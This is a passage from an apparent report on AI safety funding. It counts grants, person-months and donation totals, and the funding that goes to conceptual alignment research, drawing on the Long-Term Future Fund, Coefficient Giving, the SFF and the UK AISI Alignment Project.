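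Grant size is a poor guide to the amount of work funded. In April 2023 the fund gave Iván Godoy $6,000 ($1,000 a month) for six months of full-time study and research in Buenos Aires, tentatively on agent foundations. In September 2022 it gave John Wentworth $180,000 ($15,000 a month) for a year's work on natural abstractions. The fund's managers often aimed for about 70% of what a person could earn in industry in the same place, so stipends varied with location and experience.

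The lists are detailed enough for a rough count of conceptual grants in two calendar years. The count below includes a grant if the fund decided on it that year, the money paid one or more people for their own research, and the description mentions theoretical or conceptual work, a formal or mathematical question, or a topic within the middle definition. It excludes organisations, events, courses, grants purely for study, and projects to train or test models. Shard theory and singular learning theory count only if the work is described as theoretical or conceptual. Descriptions as vague as "alignment research" don't count.

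| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 10 | 15 |
| Different people | 11 | 14 |
| Total amount | $576,000 | $469,000 |
| Grants with a stated length | 7 | 12 |
| Person-months in those grants | 58.5 | 102 |
| Grants if doubtful cases count | 17 | 20 |

The number of grants rose by half while the money fell by almost a fifth, mainly because Wentworth's grant made up nearly a third of the 2022 total. It was unclear whether another twelve grants, seven of them from 2022, met the rules for inclusion. The twelve include one for "researching value learning" and one for a project to implement Steven Byrnes's ideas about brain-like AI. Counting them all reduces the increase in the number of grants from 50% to 18%.

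Several grants required a judgement about how much working time to count. Magdalena Wache's nine-month grant was for part-time work, which the table counts as half time because the description gives no hours. Vanessa Kosoy's grant covered half of her stipend for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paid the other half. The table counts all 24 months. Adding her grant to a list of people MIRI pays would count her twice. In May 2023 Lucius Bushnaq and Avery Griffin each received a grant that the fund described as a four-month stipend "for two people", evidently for the same project. Counting two people for each grant would give 16 person-months instead of 8.

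Two of the 2023 grants paid people for a mathematical study they had already finished, while others supported work that continued well into the next year. If each 2022 grant began the month after the decision, about 42 of the 58.5 person-months funded by the 2022 grants fell in 2023. The 2023 grants add about 68 person-months that year, so the grants with stated lengths paid for roughly 9 FTE of conceptual research in 2023. This figure includes some time spent studying, but it omits every grant without a stated length. A comparable figure for 2022 would have to include work done that year under grants made in 2021.

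Counting by award year can also omit people who are still working. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists a six-month grant to Wentworth from the second half of 2021, which a private funder paid on the fund's recommendation. His next two grants, each for a year, date from September 2022 and January 2024. A count by award year would therefore leave him out of 2023, although the September 2022 grant probably covered most of that year.

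The wording of a description can have the same effect. Nicky Pochinkov's 2022 grant counts because it was for "theoretical AI alignment research", but his 2023 grant, for work on the structure and goals of language models, doesn't. The description of David Udell's 2022 grant includes the words "conceptual research", but the description of his next grant has only "technical AI alignment research". Pochinkov may have changed direction, but it's unclear from the second description whether Udell did.

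The fund also left some grants off its lists. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees asked it not to publish reports on their grants, about twice the 25 grants counted here. Zhang and colleagues left out another 13 grantees from roughly the next year. Outsiders can't tell how many of these people did conceptual work, or whether any also had a public grant.

### What happened after April 2024?

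The latest payout report, by Zhang and colleagues, ends with awards from April 2024, so a chart of conceptual grants based on the reports alone would show them dropping to zero the next month. The downloadable *Grants Database* from EA Funds covers all its funds up to 2025, so it may fill part of the gap. Each entry lists the fund, the grantee, the amount and a summary of the project, so a grant's length appears only if it is in the summary.

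Even a complete list would partly reflect how much money the fund had. In mid-2023 it was short of cash and put on hold about 40% of the grants it would otherwise have approved. Zhang and colleagues say its standard for approving grants was highest around September. Twelve of the fifteen conceptual grants in 2023 date from January to May, and none from June to September. Some theorists may have carried on without a grant during those months or found money elsewhere.

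Part-time and independent researchers become harder to track after the fund's closure. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* dates the launch of the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, to August 2026. Individuals can apply to the new fund, but it puts more emphasis on starting organisations. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports that break down grants by cause area and size, the first before the end of 2026, but it didn't promise figures for hours or types of research.

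According to *Closing the LTFF*, the Long-Term Future Fund will distribute up to three-quarters of its remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, where several donors choose from a shared pool of applications. Most of the fund's applications have also moved there, with the applicants' consent. A researcher who would once have appeared on the fund's list may now appear on any of several lists, or only in one donor's private records.

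### Manifund, fellowships and AI Watch

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* covers grants by "regrantors", people who receive a budget from the platform and choose which projects to fund. Its entries for April 2025 to June 2026 give the month, regrantor, project and amount, but not length or hours. The whole programme has made 331 grants to 201 projects, so counting each grant as a separate project would overstate the number of projects by almost two-thirds.

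A project on "acausal" interactions, in which agents take account of each other's choices without being able to affect one another, has four rows in the list. Three regrantors gave it $80,000 between June 2025 and January 2026. The project is conceptual, and a regrantor's comment refers to a team, but the list doesn't show how many people shared the money or how long it lasted. The amount could pay one person for a year or several people for a few months.

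Fellowships are easier to convert to FTE because they often have a stated length. The PIBBSS fellowship, which brings people from other disciplines into alignment research, ran for 10 to 12 weeks in the version that Bergal and colleagues describe, so one full-time fellow is about 0.2 FTE over a year. Twenty fellows would add twenty names to a headcount but only about 4 FTE, and some of them would probably do experiments rather than conceptual research. Fellows who continue on a separate grant can appear on both the fellowship's list and the funder's list in the same year. Matt MacDermott, for example, received a grant to work on agent foundations for three months after a training programme.

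Dovetail's *Contributors* lists the five members of Alex Altair's agent foundations group but doesn't give their hours. Two are undergraduates and one is taking a master's degree, which may explain why Altair's FTE figure for the group was so much lower than McAleese's. Two of the five, Altair and Alfred Harwood, received grants from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023. Adding Dovetail's members to the fund's grantees without matching names would count both twice.

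AI Watch, a public register that Issa Rice developed, tracks people's positions over time but doesn't include their hours. Of its 7,982 positions, 73% have no end date, 98% have no subject, and only 50 are marked as technical research. The register also isn't limited to researchers. It lists 326 people for OpenAI, including investors and board members, and 178 for MIRI.

Rice last updated the AI Watch register in May 2023. It records 801 positions that began in 2021, 397 in 2022 and 2 in 2023. The later entries are almost certainly incomplete, because other counts show the field growing in those years. According to the site, its funder pays mostly for updates to existing organisations, so newcomers outside them are easy to miss. AI Watch is useful for checking whether a particular person had already worked in the field by 2023, but not for counting how many people do conceptual research now.

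### Estimating from overlapping lists

All these lists are incomplete, but the overlap between two of them can suggest how many people are on neither, as in the earlier example of a survey and a list of published authors. The usual formula estimates the total by multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap. If one list has 60 names, another has 40, and 24 names are on both, the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. The lists contain 76 different people, so an estimated 24 are on neither.

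Two lists drawn from the same forum make the estimate too low, because people who post often are likely to be on both. If this raised the overlap from 24 to 30, the estimate would fall from 100 to 80. The estimate also misses people who never use the forum, since they can't appear on either list. If there are 50 of them, the formula still gives 100 when the true total is 150.

Other pairs of lists make the estimate too high. People with permanent jobs seldom need a research stipend, so a list of staff and a list of individual grantees overlap less than they would by chance. If the overlap were 12 instead of 24, the estimate would be 200. Failing to recognize the same person on both lists also raises the estimate, and this is a problem here because some people in the field publish under pseudonyms and receive grants anonymously. Comparing lists from different years raises it too, because people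 leave and others arrive in between.

None of the counts described so far uses this method, though someone may have tried it elsewhere. The available lists are a weak basis for it, as a trial with real names shows. The conceptual grants counted above name 24 different people over 2022 and 2023, and Dovetail names five, two of whom are also among the 24. The formula gives 24 × 5 / 2 = 60, but one match would have given 120 and three would have given 40. The lists also come from different years, and Dovetail's students were less likely than Altair to have had a grant.

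A serious attempt would need longer lists from the same year, compiled in different ways. One could come from forum posts and another from university pages or conference papers. Someone would also have to check that everyone listed did conceptual work. Even if the two lists had 60 and 40 names and met all the assumptions, chance alone would leave a range of about 80 to 120 people. This would still be a headcount, and converting it to FTE would require asking at least a sample of those people how many hours they worked.

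## How much money goes to AI safety as a whole?

The rows of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated on 1 November 2026, add up to about $570 million in donations for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total consists mostly of forecasts, and both totals probably include some money twice. The best-known estimate for 2017 was $9 million. People who estimated totals for the years in between counted different things, so the growth between any two of those totals may partly reflect a change of method.

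### Totals from 2015 to 2023

In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Farquhar (2017) estimated that AI safety spending, including by companies such as DeepMind, was about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Farquhar's figure of $9 million for 2017 must have been largely a forecast, because the Centre for Effective Altruism published the article on 1 February of that year. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI $30 million for general support. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a history compiled from 323 documented events, puts Open Philanthropy's giving to technical safety in 2017 at $43.2 million, almost five times Farquhar's total for the whole field. Without the OpenAI grant, the figure would be $13.2 million, still more than Farquhar's total.

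Farquhar also warned that spending can grow faster than research. Several researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, where salaries were higher, so spending rose even though many of the same people were doing the work.

80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's database to estimate that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Unlike Farquhar's figures, this estimate left out spending by companies. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

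Stephen McAleese, who also made the two staff counts, published *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* in 2023 and updated it in January 2025. He added up the grants for work on risks from advanced AI in the main funders' databases. For 2023 he found about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the investor Jaan Tallinn, and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The total is about $80 million.

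McAleese left out a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, received in 2021. Including it would have made 2021 look like by far the field's peak year for funding, even though the institute could spend the money over many years.

### Why two totals for 2024 differ by $78 million

A commenter on McAleese's overview listed expected funding for 2024, totaling $189 million. McAleese later added up the year's grants and got $111 million.

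| Source of money | Commenter's forecast ($ million) | McAleese's later count ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 80 | 63.6 |
| AI companies' own research | 30 | – |
| Future of Life Institute | 30 | 5 |
| UK government taskforce | 20 | – |
| Jaan Tallinn (for McAleese, the SFF) | 20 | 13.2 |
| US National Science Foundation | 5 | 10 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2 | 4 |
| Two grant programmes set up by AI companies | – | 12.9 |
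| Others | 2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 189 | 111.2 |

The companies, the taskforce and the Future of Life Institute account for $75 million of the difference, and the other differences nearly cancel out. The commenter guessed that the institute could get $300 million from its cryptocurrency and would spend it over ten years, while McAleese counted the grant programmes it had announced.

The commenter projected Open Philanthropy's $80 million from its past giving, whereas McAleese's $63.6 million comes from grants the funder had published. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Berger (2025), put its 2024 commitments to technical safety research at roughly $50 million. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lowered this to $46 million. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving gave a 2024 figure of $168 million, but this also covered security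 and field-building. McAleese's figure probably falls between the funder's figures because the database includes some security and field-building work but omits some grants.

The SFF figures differ more than the table suggests. McAleese found $19.9 million in SFF grants for all causes in 2024, of which he assigned $13.2 million to AI safety. The fund's own chart, which Manifund quotes, shows $41 million for that year. McAleese may have counted only one of the fund's funding rounds.

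### The Funder Bulletin's figures for 2025 and 2026

The bulletin covers 13 funders. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026 ($ million) | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The funder's own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
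| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target in hiring materials since taken down |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Expected payments from its main round |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 1.2 | 4 | Mostly the money left when the old fund closed |
| Eight others | 61 | 334 | Mostly forecasts and estimates |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient Giving is the total of 232 grants listed on the public pages of two Coefficient Giving funds. An earlier version of the bulletin, from the summer, had $400 million from 226 grants. One of the two funds covers global catastrophic risks in general, so some of that fund's $85 million may not be for AI. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, including $157 million for technical safety.

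Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. It had committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, it had warned that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" in 2026, because it might put more effort into starting organisations that could absorb money later.

Longview's figures are harder to check. One of its staff reported over $60 million for 2025. A later job advertisement listed over $75 million, but the later figure covers all its causes. The summer version of the bulletin forecast $350 million for 2026, roughly double the growth in Longview's published running total over the first half of the year. The current version's figure is $200 million, and Longview no longer publishes a target.

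The SFF's $35 million for 2025 also covers more than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified the recipients based on their websites and found that 86% of the money, about $30 million, went to AI. In 2026 the fund recommended $63 million in its main round, more than double the top of its estimate of $14 million to $28 million.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025. The 2025 figure appears in both its grants database and a separate payout chart, so the drop is one of the better-supported findings in the bulletin.

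Older forecasts were no more accurate. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants*, a 2022 analysis, fitted a straight line to the funder's giving from 2015 to 2021 and predicted $105 million for 2025. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected $70 million. The actual amount was three to six times as high, depending on which forecast and which 2025 total are used.

### Money counted twice

The Long-Term Future Fund got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022, so adding the two funders' totals would count that money twice. McAleese subtracted these payments from Open Philanthropy's total. The commenter counted only the part of the Long-Term Future Fund's money that came from elsewhere. Both methods give the same total for the field, but they assign the money to different funders, which partly explains why the two figures for the Long-Term Future Fund differ.

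Subtracting can also remove too much. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco (2025) found that an earlier tally of effective altruist funding had dropped every grant from the charity evaluator GiveWell that listed Open Philanthropy as a donor, even when other donors had paid part of it. If Open Philanthropy had contributed $100,000 to a $1 million grant, the tally would leave out the other $900,000, which had not been counted elsewhere.

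The 2026 column has a similar overlap. Most of the roughly $2.8 million that the Long-Term Future Fund set aside for existing applicants appears to be counted in both the $4 million for the old fund and its successor and the $45 million for Lightcone Commons.

Double counting is harder to correct for pooled funds because they don't always publish how much each backer gave. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme with £27 million from governments, companies and foundations. Schmidt Sciences is one of the backers and also has its own row in the bulletin, but outsiders can't tell how much to subtract to avoid counting its contribution twice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a similar fund, which combines money from AI companies and philanthropists.

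Recipients' announcements can also lead to double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the SFF among the research nonprofit's supporters. Adding the $30 million to those funders' totals would count most or all of it twice. Manifund thinks overlaps don't substantially change its overall picture, which is plausible when a single funder accounts for more than half the money.

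### Grants for several years

McAleese attributes the swings in Open Philanthropy's yearly totals to large multi-year grants that are recorded all at once. His example is an $11 million grant in 2021 that paid for five years of work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley.

In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million for three years. Spreading this evenly would lower the funder's 2025 total by $17 million, or 4%. In a small area of research, a grant like this can change the whole trend. Suppose that theorists receive $5 million every year in one-year grants, and that in 2025 one group also gets $12 million for three years:

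| Invented totals ($ million) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant recorded in 2025 | 5 | 17 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Grant spread over three years | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

In the first row, funding for theory appears to collapse in 2026, although the group still had two years of money left. It doesn't fall in the second row until 2028, when the grant has run out.

The 2026 total contains several large grants of this kind, including Epoch AI's renewal and more than $70 million for two years of work at Redwood Research. Even if Coefficient Giving keeps funding these groups at the same rate, its recorded total could drop in 2027.

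### Promises and unpublished grants

Money that a funder commits may be paid later or never. McAleese estimates that the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised about $32 million to AI safety projects in 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November. Some grantees had to return money, and others may never have received theirs.

The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November it hadn't published a list of the grants. According to the magazine Inside Philanthropy, the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its causes by late September, but had approved agreements worth over $750 million. Manifund's figure of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 could therefore be far more than grantees receive that year.

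Recommendations can change too. The SFF's 2026 total fell by about $1.4 million within two weeks of publication. In early October the fund withdrew a recommendation for the natural abstractions researcher John Wentworth because it objected to public statements he had made. It had already paid him a smaller grant, which wouldn't appear in a list of the round's final recommendations.

Databases also omit some grants. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's database generally leaves out money it directs for donors other than Good Ventures, its main funder. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, across all causes. By mid-October 2026, the two public fund pages listed $287 million for 2026, although the funder had announced more than that for August alone. Some entries also change after publication. One fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million in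 two weeks, apparently because someone had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

Missing grants can change conclusions about funding trends. Jacco first reported that effective altruist funding for all causes had fallen steadily since 2022. A reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. After adding estimates for unpublished grants and data from more funders, Jacco withdrew the conclusion that total funding was declining, but warned that the new figures weren't comparable with those for earlier years.

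Manifund also runs Trace, a database meant to solve this problem by combining public grant lists, tax filings and recipients' announcements. It includes best guesses for funders that don't report their donations. For example, it gives an estimate of $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's total giving since its start, but lists individual grants for only 9% of that.

### Companies, universities and governments

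The bulletin mostly omits what companies, universities and governments spend. McAleese estimated company spending in 2023 by multiplying the size of each safety team by an average salary, then doubling the result to cover other costs. For DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, he got $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

Applying his cost per employee to his 2025 staff figures for the first three gives about $45 million. This is almost certainly too low. It assumes modest spending on computing and allows $400,000 to $600,000 per person for all costs, while Coefficient Giving says that some people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at big AI companies.

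McAleese's estimate for universities is even less certain. He settled on about $1 million a year, but his model's range is from $220,000, counting only academics connected with effective altruism, to $64 million, including other relevant research. The US National Science Foundation added $10 million a year in 2023 and 2024, though Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of that $20 million.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* includes government programmes and concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It attributes $159 million to UK AISI and $74 million to ARIA. But its list of individual grants totals only $335 million for all funders from January 2024 to June 2026, less than Coefficient Giving reports for 2025 alone. The list must omit much philanthropic money, so it can't establish which source is larger.

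### The trend since 2022

Funding probably dipped after 2022 and then rose steeply. The FTX money disappeared in November 2022. Open Philanthropy's giving peaked at $81.7 million in 2021, according to the *Genealogy*, and was $46 million in 2023 by McAleese's count. The figures come from different tallies, so the size of the dip is uncertain.

The rise since 2024 is much clearer, because Coefficient Giving has published figures for the same set of programmes: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and a forecast of over $1 billion for 2026. Multi-year grants can't explain all of the rise. If every commitment were spread evenly over three years, and commitments in 2023 were no larger than in 2024, grantees would have had at most $229 million to spend in 2025 and about $506 million in 2026, more than double.

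Some of the extra money pays for things other than more researchers. Coefficient Giving says it encourages grantees to plan for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. Theorists need little computing, so their share of the money could fall even if their share of the field's researchers stayed the same.

None of these totals separates conceptual from empirical work, and conceptual grants are too small to change them noticeably. The Long-Term Future Fund's conceptual grants to individuals, as counted earlier, came to $469,000 in 2023, which is less than 0.1% of the bulletin's 2025 total.

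## How much of the money reaches conceptual research?

No funder publishes a total for conceptual research. Publicly announced funding for agendas that fit the middle definition came to about $1.9 million across 2023 and 2024, roughly 1% of the AI safety grants that McAleese counted for those years. Much more money arrived in 2026, mainly through Resolution and a grant programme led by UK AISI, but both fund theory and experiments together.

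### Barnes's analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants

In October 2024 Tom Barnes spent a few hours classifying the technical AI safety grants made by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). For *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, he took the grants listed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", excluded those for policy, and labelled each of the rest with a focus area, such as evaluations, interpretability or field-building, or as "Multiple" or "Other". He then grouped these labels into five clusters: "Empirical", "Theory", "Forecasting & Evaluating", "Fieldbuilding" and "Other". He relied mostly on the grants' names and warned that there were definitely errors.

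Barnes found $28 million of technical grants for 2024 so far, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Most of these grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Technical grants for other work came to $62.1 million in 2022, $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a fall of 83% in two years. He doesn't explain the projection, but it matches ten months of grants scaled up to a full year. The other 32% of the $28 million is about $9 million, and adding a fifth makes $10.8 million.

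His written findings don't include a total for "Theory", but they show that it received less than $9 million in 2024, because that sum also covered interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, field-building and other work.

Sorting by name may also have hidden some funding for theory. A grant for an organisation's general support, like the one Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI in 2017, can pay for proofs, experiments or office rent. Barnes could have recognised a group that does only theory, but would have counted funding for theorists in a mixed organisation under "Multiple" or an empirical heading.

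A good part of the 2022 total was for experiments, so the fall since then doesn't show that theorists lost money. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records a single $16.6 million bundle of grants from April 2022, whose research directions included interpretability. If Barnes included it, it made up 27% of his total for that year. If theory had received $2 million every year (an invented figure), its share of the grants outside evaluations would have risen from 3% to 19% as the total fell.

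### How the funder replied

In a comment under the post, a grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's technical safety team agreed with most of the analysis but noted that two months of 2024 remained and that some approved grants weren't on the website yet. The $28 million was therefore a modest underestimate and not directly comparable with the figures for 2022 and 2023.

Coefficient Giving has since put its technical safety commitments for 2024 at $46 million, $18 million more than Barnes found. If evaluations took 68% of the larger sum too, about $15 million went to everything else, 76% less than in 2022. If none of the extra $18 million went to evaluations, everything else received $27 million, 57% less than in 2022. The decline was large either way, provided that Barnes and the funder mean roughly the same thing by technical safety. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*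 reports a figure of about $12 million for the funder's "technical alignment and oversight" projects in 2024, which is close to Barnes's projection. Open Philanthropy is the magazine's main funder.

Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy also paid for technical field-building through a separate programme, which Barnes's filter left out. Some theorists probably got money that way. The 2024 Shallow Review, for example, lists Open Philanthropy among the backers of shard theory only for funding MATS.

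Barnes and the grantmaker disagreed about whether evaluations make AI safer. Barnes counted theory, interpretability and control as "direct" safety research, and evaluations and field-building as "investment" that might help later. He worried that evaluations would show dangerous systems emerging without stopping anyone from building them. The grantmaker answered that evidence of what models can do, and how fast that is changing, can persuade people to put more effort into safeguards.

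Peter Favaloro, who also made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a reply to a different post that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical grants over the previous year or two, partly because the funder found it hard to hire technical people. When it looked for opportunities it was missing, it was also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. On this account, the low point in 2024 came from a shortage of grantmakers and ready projects rather than a judgment against theory. But a small team can only assess work its members understand, which may have affected theory more than other areas.

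### Funding by agenda in 2023 and 2024

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists any publicly announced funding for each agenda over the two years. The table shows its entries for the agendas covered by the three definitions. An empty cell means the reviewers found no amount or no funder.

| Agenda or group | Definition | Announced funding, 2023–24 | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learning-theoretic agenda | Narrow | $123,000 | EA Funds, Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), ARIA |
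| Altair's agent foundations group | Narrow | $60,000 | Long-Term Future Fund |
| Natural abstractions | Narrow | | EA Funds |
| Measuring optimisation | Narrow | | Center on Long-Term Risk, EA Funds |
| Boundaries between agents and their surroundings | Narrow | | |
| Heuristic explanations (ARC) | Middle | $1.7 million | Future of Life Institute, SFF |
| AI that works out its own objective | Middle | $55,000 | SFF |
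| Behaviour alignment theory | Middle | | |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Broad | Over $10 million | UK government, Open Philanthropy, SFF, Mila/CIFAR |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Broad | $1,327,000 | Polaris Ventures, SFF, Community Foundation Ireland |
| FOCAL | Broad | | Cooperative AI Foundation, Polaris Ventures |
| Agents made up of smaller agents | Broad | | SFF |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Broad | | Astera Institute |
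| Pluralistic alignment | Broad | | Foresight, possibly Midjourney |

The amounts add up to $183,000 for the narrow definition, $1.9 million for the middle one and just over $13 million for the broad one. ARC accounts for 88% of the middle sum, and guaranteed-safe AI makes up about three-quarters of the broad one. By comparison, the review lists $10.3 million for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that mostly runs experiments.

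These sums are certainly too low. Without ARC, the middle group's announced funding was $238,000, or $119,000 a year. The reviewers estimated that at least 9.5 FTE worked on those agendas in 2024, which leaves about $12,500 per person per year. Most of these people must have had other money, from a university, an unlisted grant or their savings. In 2023 alone, the Long-Term Future Fund's conceptual grants to individuals, as counted earlier, totaled more than twice the narrow sum for both years, although some were for work outside the narrow definition. The review has no amount for natural abstractions, even though the fund gave John Wentworth a one-year grant in January 2024. The reviewers admit that finding out how much each agenda received "proves to be hard".

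The list of funders is probably more reliable than the amounts. Open Philanthropy isn't named as a backer of any of the eight agendas in the middle definition. EA Funds or its Long-Term Future Fund backed four of them, and the SFF backed three. Some of Open Philanthropy's money reached theorists indirectly, because it paid for about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's budget in 2022. The list is consistent with critics' complaint that non-empirical work is mostly missing from Open Philanthropy's portfolio. Since most of theorists' direct funding came from elsewhere, Barnes's chart of Open Philanthropy's grants is a poor guide to how they fared between 2022 and 2024.

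Nobody has updated these figures. Arb Research's 2025 edition still lists the funders of each agenda, sometimes as broadly as "most of the industry", but no longer gives amounts.

### Other funders of theory

Of the two funds that appear most often next to the middle agendas, the Long-Term Future Fund has since shrunk and closed, while the SFF has grown. The SFF isn't a replacement, because its totals don't separate theory from experiments and it mostly supports organisations, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund paid many people working alone. When the SFF withdrew its recommendation for Wentworth, an agenda with only a few researchers lost a major source of money at once.

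ARIA's importance depends heavily on whether guaranteed-safe AI counts as conceptual research. ARIA is one of the largest public funders of guaranteed-safe AI, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* credits it with $74 million for AI safety altogether. If guaranteed-safe AI counts, ARIA may have funded more conceptual research than all the private funds in the table combined. Otherwise, its known contribution is its indirect support for Vanessa Kosoy.

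Universities pay theorists ordinary salaries, which no grant database records as alignment funding, even if a professor spends one day a week proving theorems about AI agents. Outside grants to these theorists are easy to miss. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Ariel Procaccia at Harvard $233,264 for 2024 and 2025 to study how to align an AI system with a group of people instead of one person. Another of its Harvard grants supports work on Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a strategy before the others choose theirs. Procaccia's grant is larger than the announced funding for the whole narrow group in 2023 and 2024, but both projects would count only under the broad definition.

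Money from private donors is the hardest to trace. The Astera Institute pays for Steven Byrnes's work, but the Shallow Review doesn't list an amount. Organisations can also support theorists from their own reserves, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did when it paid half of Kosoy's stipend. Outsiders may never see a separate figure for this support.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals

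In early 2025, Open Philanthropy issued the open call that Favaloro had promised. Its *Request for Proposals* set aside about $40 million to spend over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants began with a 300-word outline and could ask for anything from computing credits to the money to start an organisation. The call listed 21 research areas, marking eight as favourites and three as areas where proposals would face "a high bar".

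The funder marked three research areas with daggers and advised anyone choosing between topics to avoid them. Two of the three were the areas most open to conceptual work. One was clearer thinking about the risks of powerful AI and which research might reduce them, and the other was entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

One explicitly theoretical area, on "inductive biases", had neither a star nor a dagger. Inductive biases are the tendencies that lead a network to learn one pattern instead of another that fits its training data equally well. The area included the question of how likely training is to produce a scheming model. An even split of the $40 million among all 21 areas was unlikely, but it would have given this one $1.9 million, about as much as the middle agendas' announced funding for 2023 and 2024 together.

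Some theorists could also apply under a starred area. The funder wanted methods for estimating the probability of a rare, harmful output from the structure of a network's internal activity, when sampling would miss it. ARC had published work on this problem in 2024. However, applicants could also win such a grant by testing estimation methods on existing models. Theory about present-day networks therefore had a good chance of funding, while general theories of agents would have had to compete under a heading with a dagger.

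Open Philanthropy said that its 21 areas were biased towards subjects its evaluators knew, and didn't claim that they were objectively the most important. It said its priorities would probably change. It also said that trusting superhuman AI seems to require fundamental research towards a more principled theory of how AI systems behave, but warned that such research often takes years or decades to become useful. So it valued some theory in principle but was more eager to fund experiments in the months ahead. The call was part of the funder's technical safety spending in 2025, and the total for that year doesn't separate theory from experiments.

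### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million (about $20 million), more than Transformer's estimate of what Open Philanthropy gave to alignment and oversight in all of 2024. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners added £12 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and funded 60 projects. Open Philanthropy had found few projects ready to start, but UK AISI found dozens by advertising to mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists and helping shortlisted teams improve their plans.

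The programme was unusually open to theory. In its introduction for AI safety researchers, UK AISI wrote that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought they underrated. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists the subjects roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Two of the programme's advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, described its approach as a search for provable guarantees. Some of the questions come directly from conceptual agendas. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* cites Kosoy and asks for guarantees about agents that could run on real hardware, rather than idealised reasoners that no computer could run. But it also asks researchers to formalise, and then test experimentally, the idea that rules for debate shrink the space of false arguments faster than the space of true ones.

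Funders and universities have described ten awards in enough detail for a rough estimate of theory's share. A project counts here as mainly theoretical if its main promised product is a definition, formal model, framework or proof, rather than a system, a dataset, or tests of trained models. UK AISI described three of the awards, Brooks (2026) described four Canadian ones in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, Stanford MS&E described two more in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) announced the tenth.

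| Recipient | What the project is to produce | Mainly theoretical? |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | An economic framework for rules and incentives around AI systems | Yes |
| Zhijing Jin | Game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents | Yes |
| Ben Van Roy | A mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous misaligned system | Yes |
| Linglong Kong | A statistical framework for correcting models through further training | Unclear |
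| John Duchi, Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | An account of the data that agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Unclear |
| LawZero | A system, Scientist AI, that judges sources and checks its own hypotheses | No |
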